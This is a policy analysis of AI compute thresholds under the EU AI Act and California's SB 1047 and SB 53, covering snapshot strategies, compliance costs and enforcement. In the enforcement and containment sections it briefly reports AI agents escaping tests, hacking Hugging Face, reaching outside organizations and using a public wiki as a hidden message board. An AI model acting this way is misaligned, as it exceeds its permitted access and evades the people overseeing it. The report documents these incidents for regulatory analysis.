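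The most extreme figures come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company used more compute to post-train that model than had been used to pre-train its base. Composer 2.5 started from an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the total compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. These are specialized models that started from a finished base, so the share is weak evidence about a developer that does its own pre-training.

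Research on the best way to divide a training budget gives lower figures. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the most efficient share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Both models are tiny by commercial standards, and the trend may not continue. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model of training. It found that pre-training should get the largest share, and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls.

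Heavier post-training raises F. If post-training cost as much as pre-training, finishing the snapshot would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training also costs a lot per operation. In the reinforcement learning for Olmo's reasoning version, the chips that updated the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for other chips to generate its practice answers. Post-training also takes time, so a company that post-trains two models may have to release one late. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI could not quickly have expanded post-training to the scale of GPT-4.5's total training compute, because of the schedule and the experiments required.

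Where the law counts post-training towards the threshold, as the preamble to the EU's AI Act does, the developer also has to take the snapshot earlier. If reinforcement learning uses 28% of the 10^26 FLOP, pre-training and its decay have to fit into the other 72%. The developer would then have to branch off after about 19 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the full model's data.

Heavy reinforcement learning can also mean that a split takes almost no extra work. Some models will cross the threshold only during post-training. The developer can then sell the last version from before the crossing, which has already had its learning-rate decay and much of its post-training. Cursor releases an improved version from the middle of this stage to its users several times a day, so such versions are good enough to sell. The snapshot argument is strongest for these models, but customers who get the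 earlier version miss the later part of reinforcement learning, the stage that has brought much of the recent progress.

### What customers in the regulated market lose

In Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison, the regulated market gets a compliant product and the company decides what to sell to everyone else. Josephson's snapshot changes what the regulated market gets. The company saves the cost of complying there, C, but it also loses some profit, H, because it is now selling those customers a weaker model. Compared with selling one compliant model everywhere, the snapshot pays only if

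G + C > F + H

If G is $100 million, F is $20 million and C is close to zero, the plan fails once H passes $80 million. For a company that earns $1 billion in the regulated market, that is a loss of 8% of its earnings there.

H could easily be that large if a rival complies and sells its best model there. One way to judge the snapshot's handicap is to convert computation into time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model with a third of the computation is a little over seven months behind, though the conversion is crude. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of model ability grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, which suggests that a lag of a given length now leaves a model further behind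 in ability than it used to.

Weaker models find buyers, usually because they are cheap. Cursor sells Composer 2.5 for $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 69.3%, against 82.7% for GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI has since replaced. On a set of software problems in several programming languages, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, 79.8% to 77.8%. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it cost a tenth to a sixtieth as much as the higher-effort GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 variants ranked above it.

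A snapshot costs about as much to run as the full model because it has the same number of parameters and needs about as much computation per answer. The company would therefore have to cut its price without having cut its costs. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, and Josephson's summary table includes training one as a way to stay under the threshold. By the revised Chinchilla constants, a model with half the parameters, trained to the same 10^26 FLOP, would need about half the computation per answer and have a loss of 1.888, slightly worse than the snapshot's 1.882. But a smaller model is an early fork and needs its own training run, which costs up to $560 million by Denain and Wu's formula.

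A developer that already sells a smaller model below the threshold has paid to train it. If it offers that model in the regulated market and keeps its largest one out, F is close to zero. H still applies and varies by customer. Someone who wants help with routine letters may not notice the difference, while a software company that depends on the strongest model available probably will.

### Which duties can stop at the border

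If the developer decides to sell its full model in the regulated market after all, it has to meet the duties the law attaches to that model. Whether a duty also affects customers elsewhere depends on what it requires.

| Duty | Can the company limit it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI system | Yes, with a change to the interface |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, by switching them on according to the user's location |
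| Training the model to refuse certain requests | Yes, with more post-training and testing |
| Human review of how customers use the model | Yes, and the cost per user is a reason to do so |
| Changes to the pre-training data | Only by training a second model |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly, since the results hold for the same model anywhere |
| Publishing safety documents | No, since people anywhere can read them |
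| Security of the model's weights | Mostly not |
| A company-wide safety framework | Mostly not |
| Reporting serious incidents | Only the report itself |

A company can find a duty technically easy to extend abroad and still apply it only at home. Human review is an example, because the number of reviewers needed grows almost in proportion to the number of users. Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 estimate cited by Siegmann and Anderljung. They expected some of the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and monitoring after sale to follow the same pattern.

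Anyone who copies a model's weights, which are its parameters, has the model. A company that serves customers worldwide may keep copies in data centers on several continents, and a thief needs only one. Guarding only the copy in the regulated market would not protect people there, since a thief could steal another copy and use it against people in any country. A company that sells a separate snapshot has separate weights and could guard the larger model less well, but it would save little if both models sit on the same network and the same staff look after them.

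A safety framework is a company's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model fails. Siegmann and Anderljung discuss the similar quality-management system that the draft AI Act required. A company with a single system for all its markets must either upgrade it or run two, while one that already has two can upgrade only the European one. Most decisions under a safety framework, such as whether to continue a training run or who may use the model internally, concern a model that the company is training for every market at once, so two sets of rules for them would make little sense. Release decisions are easier to separate because a company can hold a model back in one country and launch it in another.

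Incident-reporting rules spread the practice of looking for incidents across borders more readily than they spread the information. To report serious incidents, a company needs people and systems that notice them. Some incidents, such as a theft of weights or a model escaping its controls during an internal test, are not tied to any one market, so the company will monitor its whole operation. But the report goes to one regulator, and governments elsewhere learn of it only if that regulator or the company tells them.

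Siegmann and Anderljung came to a similar list for the draft AI Act. They thought the requirements most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The list suits a compute rule only if the developer is subject to the rule, which depends on what the threshold applies to. If the duties attach only to models sold in the regulated market, a developer that sells a snapshot below the threshold there has none of them, including those it could not have confined to one country. If they attach to any company that does business there and has trained a model above the threshold, the company is covered wherever it sells the larger model, and selling the snapshot does not remove those duties.

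## The European Union's 10^25 line: one model for the world or a separate one for Europe

The AI Act's compute threshold applies to models placed on the EU market. Models still in research or development fall outside the Act, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A developer could therefore keep its largest model out of Europe and offer Europeans a version saved before training crossed the threshold, as Josephson expected companies to do in California. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, so companies have had sixteen months to try this.

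### From 10^25 operations to "systemic risk"

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any such model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute has these capabilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the aim is to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing.

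Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or after it learns that the model will, so the deadline can fall before training ends. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the preamble, providers should know in advance because training on this scale takes so much planning. With its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it carries the burden of proof. The argument has to rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

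The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A snapshot sold in place of a flagship could easily have that many. A company that stays under the line avoids the presumption but could still end up with the same duties.

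The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It must do so when better algorithms or hardware make the threshold outdated. The threshold was still 10^25 on July 27, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

Like the preamble, the Commission's 2025 guidelines count the compute used for synthetic data and later rounds of training toward the threshold. Under the guidelines, a company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that. Cursor would qualify as a provider of Composer 2.5, since the additional training took more than five times as much compute as the base model.

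A smaller or more efficient variant of a large general-purpose model is also a general-purpose model, so a developer can't leave the Act's basic tier by shrinking its model. That rule does not obviously cover a snapshot, because the developer takes it before the larger model exists. But the guidelines also treat everything a provider does after starting a large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle, so a regulator might argue that the snapshot and the flagship are the same model.

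### The duties above the line

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. Systemic risks range from chemical and biological weapons to cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

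Of these four, the duty to reduce risks is the easiest to confine to Europe, since a company could meet part of it with filters.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory has to write a safety framework that states in advance which risks it will accept. Before releasing a model in Europe, it must send a report on the model's risks and tests to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. It usually has to bring in outside evaluators too. It must also report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other kinds of harm.

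Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, which depends on the compute threshold. It turned down the chapters on transparency and copyright, which also apply to smaller models.

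Meta signed no part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model above the line that it offers in Europe, but it has to show compliance in some other way. Fewer companies took on safety work than signed the safety chapter, because several small firms signed the whole Code and the chapter requires nothing of a firm without a model above 10^25.

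### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company can also be fined for giving false or incomplete answers, which would include misstating its training compute.

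Shortly before these powers began, the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, to 2027 and 2028 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission had proposed the delay because national authorities and technical standards were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes cosmetic and thinks the EU mainly gained time. The delay did not change the compute rule. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the enforcement powers over model providers do not depend on the high-risk rules.

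The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and turns to its formal powers when those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests, most of them companies that had not already been talking to the office. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

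The Commission took a harder tone after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. In July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

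In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on the Euronews report, says that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. None of these steps was a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

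Enforcement depends on a small staff. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A company that expects this pressure to succeed has less reason to change its practices anywhere, including in Europe.

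### A snapshot for Europe

The snapshot strategy is less attractive under the EU's threshold than under California's, because the snapshot would have to be much weaker. The model in the earlier example, with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 10^14 tokens of training data, reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 3.3 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the data. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, a snapshot taken at that point has a loss about 0.079 higher than the full model's, more than four times the gap for a snapshot taken at 10^26 FLOP. At the rate of efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimate, a thirtieth of the compute corresponds to a lag of almost two years. For a flagship trained on 10^26 FLOP, the lag would be about fifteen months.

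A company that chose this route would be selling European customers a model one or two years out of date, when they could buy a current one from its competitors. It would avoid the tests and security work, but it would want to do most of that work for its flagship anyway. Complying, or arguing for an exemption under Article 52, looks cheaper in almost every case.

There is no well-documented case of a developer selling a model trained with less compute in Europe to stay under 10^25. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere on August 7, 2025, five days after the duties took effect. Companies do sell smaller models in Europe, but they sell them because they are cheap to run, and they sell the same models in other markets.

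This evidence is weaker than it would be after several years of enforcement. Until August 2026 a company could ignore the duties without risking a fine, so it had little reason to make a separate version. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice one, since most leading developers keep their training compute secret. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to tell reporters which model versions were available in the EU. Article 52 requires a public list of models with systemic risk, which, if complete, would make it easier to see whether a company's flagship was missing.

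### Late and missing releases

Several AI products launched late in Europe, and some others have never launched there. Critics of EU regulation often cite these cases together, but different laws caused them.

Meta's case is the most informative because the company released a model above the threshold in the EU and withheld several below it. In July 2024 it let Europeans download Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold. That month it also told Axios that it would keep its coming multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, out of the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The largest of these, in the Llama 3.2 series, had 90 billion parameters. Even if Meta had trained all 90 billion on 15 trillion tokens, the training would have taken only 8 × 10^24 operations.

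Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was about data protection. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission had asked it to stop its plans to train on European users' public posts. Neither model yet faced duties under the AI Act, so we cannot tell from the comparison how Meta would behave under enforcement. But in April 2025, four months before the duties began, Meta excluded Europeans from its Llama 4 license too. By the 6 × N × D rule, training the two models it released in that series took between 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, again well below the 10^25 line.

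| Product | What happened in the EU | Law involved | Evidence against the compute threshold as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 multimodal models | License excludes EU-based developers | Mainly data protection | Below 10^25, while a larger text model was available |
| Meta AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025 in a limited form | Data protection | The dispute was over training on users' posts |
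| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in April 2025, about five months late | Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Apple objected to opening its features to competitors |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | Arrived in October 2024, several weeks late | OpenAI named no single law | It ran on GPT-4o, which Europeans already had |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Arrived in February 2025, almost three months late | OpenAI named no single law | Britain and Switzerland also had to wait |

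All of these delays began before August 2025. The AI Act may still have contributed to some of them, since companies can become cautious before a new law applies. The compute threshold is an especially poor explanation for a delayed feature, because its duties attach to the underlying model. A company that already sells GPT-4o in Europe does not reduce its duties under Article 55 by withholding the model's voice feature.

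In June 2026, according to Cornelißen, the United States abruptly blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model's absence from Europe therefore does not prove that the cause is European.

### Safety practices older than the Act

When a company sells one model everywhere, European law protects customers elsewhere only if the law leads the company to do something for that model that it would not otherwise have done. There is less evidence for this than for companies selling one model everywhere.

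Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At an international summit in Seoul that May, these three and others, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised to publish such frameworks. Most did so within about a year. The frameworks do not set looser risk limits for customers outside Europe. Meta has a framework even though it refused to sign the Code.

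The signatories' frameworks apply worldwide, but most of them already did when the EU's duties began. Influence also ran from the companies to the law, since the drafters of the Code built on what the companies were doing. A comparison of European law with company practice would therefore overstate how far the EU's rules have spread, because some of the similarity comes from the law adopting what the largest companies already did.

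The Act more plausibly changed things that the voluntary promises had left out or left vague. A company could rewrite its own framework whenever it liked. Under the Act, the AI Office can fine a company if it finds the company's risk assessment inadequate. The Act also added a duty to report to a regulator. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks before it confirmed the incident publicly, so the report may not have been prompt.

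In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed third-party evaluation and an antitrust waiver that would let AI companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that Europe had made much of what he proposed law a year earlier. Anthropic had signed the Code, so his proposal is some evidence that the European duties had not yet produced strong outside evaluation for every leading model, though he may also have wanted something stricter than the Code requires.

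The EU's separate effect was easiest to measure in the second half of 2025, when the Commission could not yet impose fines. From 2026 on, that effect is harder to isolate because California's law requires similar documents from the same companies.

### Tests on unreleased models

The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic raise the question of how early in development the European duties begin. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. Constantin adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Companies do not build separate environments of this kind for Europe and the rest of the world, so if the Commission can require better containment, everyone benefits.

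Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, not to an agent escaping into another company's systems.

The Commission could point out that a provider must notify it as soon as the provider knows a model will cross 10^25, which can be before training ends, and that Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The exemption also ends when a model goes on sale, so the companies would find it harder to rely on if some of the models running in the tests were already available in Europe.

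Google once benefited from a similar gap in copyright law. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how Google scanned books in the United States, where the courts accepted this as fair use, and offered the resulting search service to Europeans. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it had happened elsewhere. On the lawyers' reading of the AI Act, a developer could likewise run a dangerous test in California, and European rules would apply to the model only when the developer offered the finished product for sale.

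If the Commission wins this dispute, EU law will have made testing in American laboratories safer, but part of that change will not be de facto diffusion. A company that changes its containment because the AI Office orders it to is obeying a law that applies to it. Diffusion in the stricter sense would begin when the company makes the same change for models it never intends to sell in Europe.

### Two forecasts for the AI Act, and later doubts

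In 2022, when the Act was still a draft without a compute threshold, Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to have a partial de facto effect. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted "a limited Brussels Effect" in the title of a paper published the same year. Engler and Markus Anderljung discussed their differences that November in *Policy Debate: The Brussels effect*, an online event of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Anderljung suspected that they might agree on most of the facts but sum them up differently.

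Engler's best example was hiring software. Vendors often build a separate model for each job opening at each company, using local data, so a separate version for Europe adds little cost. He thought such a vendor might keep its records the same way everywhere but skip risk management and human oversight where no law required them. He expected Europe's rules to spread more on global platforms such as LinkedIn, which would find it harder to maintain two versions of an algorithm.

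They disagreed about medical devices for a different reason. Both thought a manufacturer would prefer a single product. But Engler doubted that the EU was imposing its rules unilaterally on American manufacturers, because they sell heavily in Europe and help set its standards. He called this partly a matter of definition. The same doubt applies to the Code of Practice, because its safety chapter resembles frameworks that American companies had already written.

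Anderljung thought a de facto effect was possible for foundation models, the large general models that companies build other products on, especially if complying meant retraining them. He also warned that the content of a rule could prevent it from spreading. If the EU required models to be trained only on European data, companies would have to build a separate model for Europe and would have no reason to sell it elsewhere.

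Engler opposed the general-purpose rules that the member states were then discussing. He called the proposal "deeply confused", saying it defined such models poorly and treated their existence as dangerous regardless of use. The final Act addressed the first complaint by setting a numerical threshold, but it left the second largely unresolved, because a 10^25 presumption is still a judgment about a model before anyone knows its uses.

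For models above the line, Anderljung's expectation has held up better than Engler's. The hiring vendors Engler discusses have hundreds of local models, while a frontier developer has one flagship and can hardly manage its risks for Europeans alone. Anderljung's reasoning only partly explains this, since Article 55 rarely forces a company to retrain a model. The rules spread mainly through testing and security work, which a company can hardly confine to one market. Engler's more limited forecast may still prove right for filters and other safeguards on a model's use.

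Two later analyses are more skeptical about the EU's reach. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because governments have too much at stake in AI to let another jurisdiction set the rules. They accept that the EU can sometimes set a world standard. Apple put USB-C ports on every new iPhone after an EU rule required them, but no other government cared much about keeping the old port.

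Their argument fits the compute duties less well than rules on data and copyright, where one jurisdiction's requirements can directly contradict another's. A company can run the tests the EU requires without breaking an American law, even if the American government dislikes European regulation. A conflict over enforcement is more likely, as the reaction to Google's fine suggests, and could discourage the Commission from using its powers.

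In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok doubts that the European market is large enough to spread the EU's AI rules abroad by its size alone. Many countries now want their own models, trained on their own languages and data, and the United States and China use subsidies and export controls to promote their industries. Mok contrasts this with EU data protection law, which he says became a de facto global standard. Frankenreiter's website data suggest that the law had less influence abroad than this contrast implies.

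The trend toward national models would still weaken a de facto effect, because a developer that sells only in its own country has no European customers to lose. Anderljung gave this as a case in which diffusion would fail. For now, the companies that train the largest models outside China mostly sell them in Europe too. The EU's influence over these companies depends on whether they keep selling there and whether they believe the AI Office will use its powers.

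## California's 10^26 line: the vetoed SB 1047 and the enacted SB 53

California's legislature has twice passed a compute rule, so Josephson's hypothetical is now partly real. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He signed the second, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Both bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure California took from the federal government.

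### A federal number

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) used the Cold War-era Defense Production Act to make AI companies report their largest models to the federal government. They had to describe how they trained each model, how they protected its weights and how it performed in adversarial tests. Until the Commerce Department set a permanent definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster at that threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed, or in 33 days at 35% of full speed.

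The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. Such a model might help somebody design a pathogen even if it were much smaller than a chatbot. Neither California bill included the lower threshold.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By then, California's SB 1047 had already used the order's main compute threshold, as the law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out while the bill was before the legislature. The bill's definition of a large computing cluster also matched the order's, including the speed of the network connections.

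### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

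The cost test would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's low estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. If that price had halved, the developer could have used about 2.9 × 10^26. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

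Before training began, SB 1047 would have required the developer to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally except for training and evaluation.

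The bill would also have required an independent audit every year and a signed statement of compliance from a senior executive. Companies that rented out large clusters would have had to identify customers who might be training a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations, including updates to the threshold. Josephson had imagined a similar expert panel in 2022.

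The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that its requirements were "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. But the state's chamber of commerce thanked Newsom for his veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the global center of the industry (CalChamber 2024). Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed the bill.

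OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that moving would not help them, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Josephson had likewise concluded about his own rule that a developer can move its offices more easily than give up its Californian customers.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold itself. He asked whether a state should regulate models by their cost and number of computations or by their actual risks. He thought a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system doing a basic task would face the same strict standards as one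 making critical decisions.

The first complaint is that the threshold misses dangerous models, and the second is that it catches harmless uses. Both are fair, since compute is a crude filter. But the first is a reason to cover more models, perhaps with something like Biden's lower threshold for biology, and Newsom did not propose that. The second is a stronger objection to SB 1047 than to compute thresholds in general. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to decide only which models get tested, and the test results to decide most of what follows. SB 1047's release ban fit that plan because it depended on a model's risk. The audit and shutdown requirements did not, because they applied to every covered model, however harmless it turned out to be.

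When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 line and no provision for smaller or specialized models, so the threshold cannot have been a decisive obstacle. He may have changed his mind or made a political compromise. His decisions are also consistent with the reasonable principle that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties it triggers are light.

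### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Under its motto, "trust but verify," companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and others would check them. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put much of this into law.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training therefore crosses the threshold if post-training adds more than 2 × 10^25. SB 53 has no cost test and no separate threshold for companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. It is unclear whether a company that makes small changes to a very large open model has to count the original developer's computation as its own.

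Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates has annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other topics, how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protects the weights, and uses outside evaluators. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that companies are free to choose the rules but then have to follow them.

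The company must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Smaller developers above the compute line publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the languages a model supports. No developer has to disclose how many operations went into training, though Josephson had assumed that developers would report this figure to a state official. Without it, an outsider may not be able to tell which models the law covers.

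Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who work on these risks may take their concerns to the authorities without retaliation. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for this protection. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

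| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the full duties | All developers of covered models | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Company sets its own standard and must follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | No prohibition |
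| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some failures without harm | Within 15 days, mostly after serious harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Had to identify large customers | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
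| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been between $12 million and $56 million, based on Denain and Wu's estimate of what 10^26 operations cost. It would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million can also be imposed for a missing document. But $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have SB 53's full duties. The EU's maximum fine is at least fifteen times SB 53's.

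The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it, which Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes to lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what lawmakers removed to satisfy opponents. An earlier version had a maximum penalty of $10 million, independent audits from 2030, protection for contractors and a revenue test that began at $100 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it outright, and three others, including the chamber of commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. The committee noted that some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes.

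SB 53 dropped nearly everything in SB 1047 that could have stopped a release or forced a company to make a model safer than it wanted to. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes what is left as disclosure of a company's intentions, without proof that it can carry them out. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The law still has some value because a company can now be penalized for breaking its framework or making misleading statements about it, whereas it could previously abandon a voluntary promise without legal consequences.

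### The first year

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. It commits the company to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company assigns the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier determines which safeguards are required.

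*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counts these as at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks, "critical". But the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

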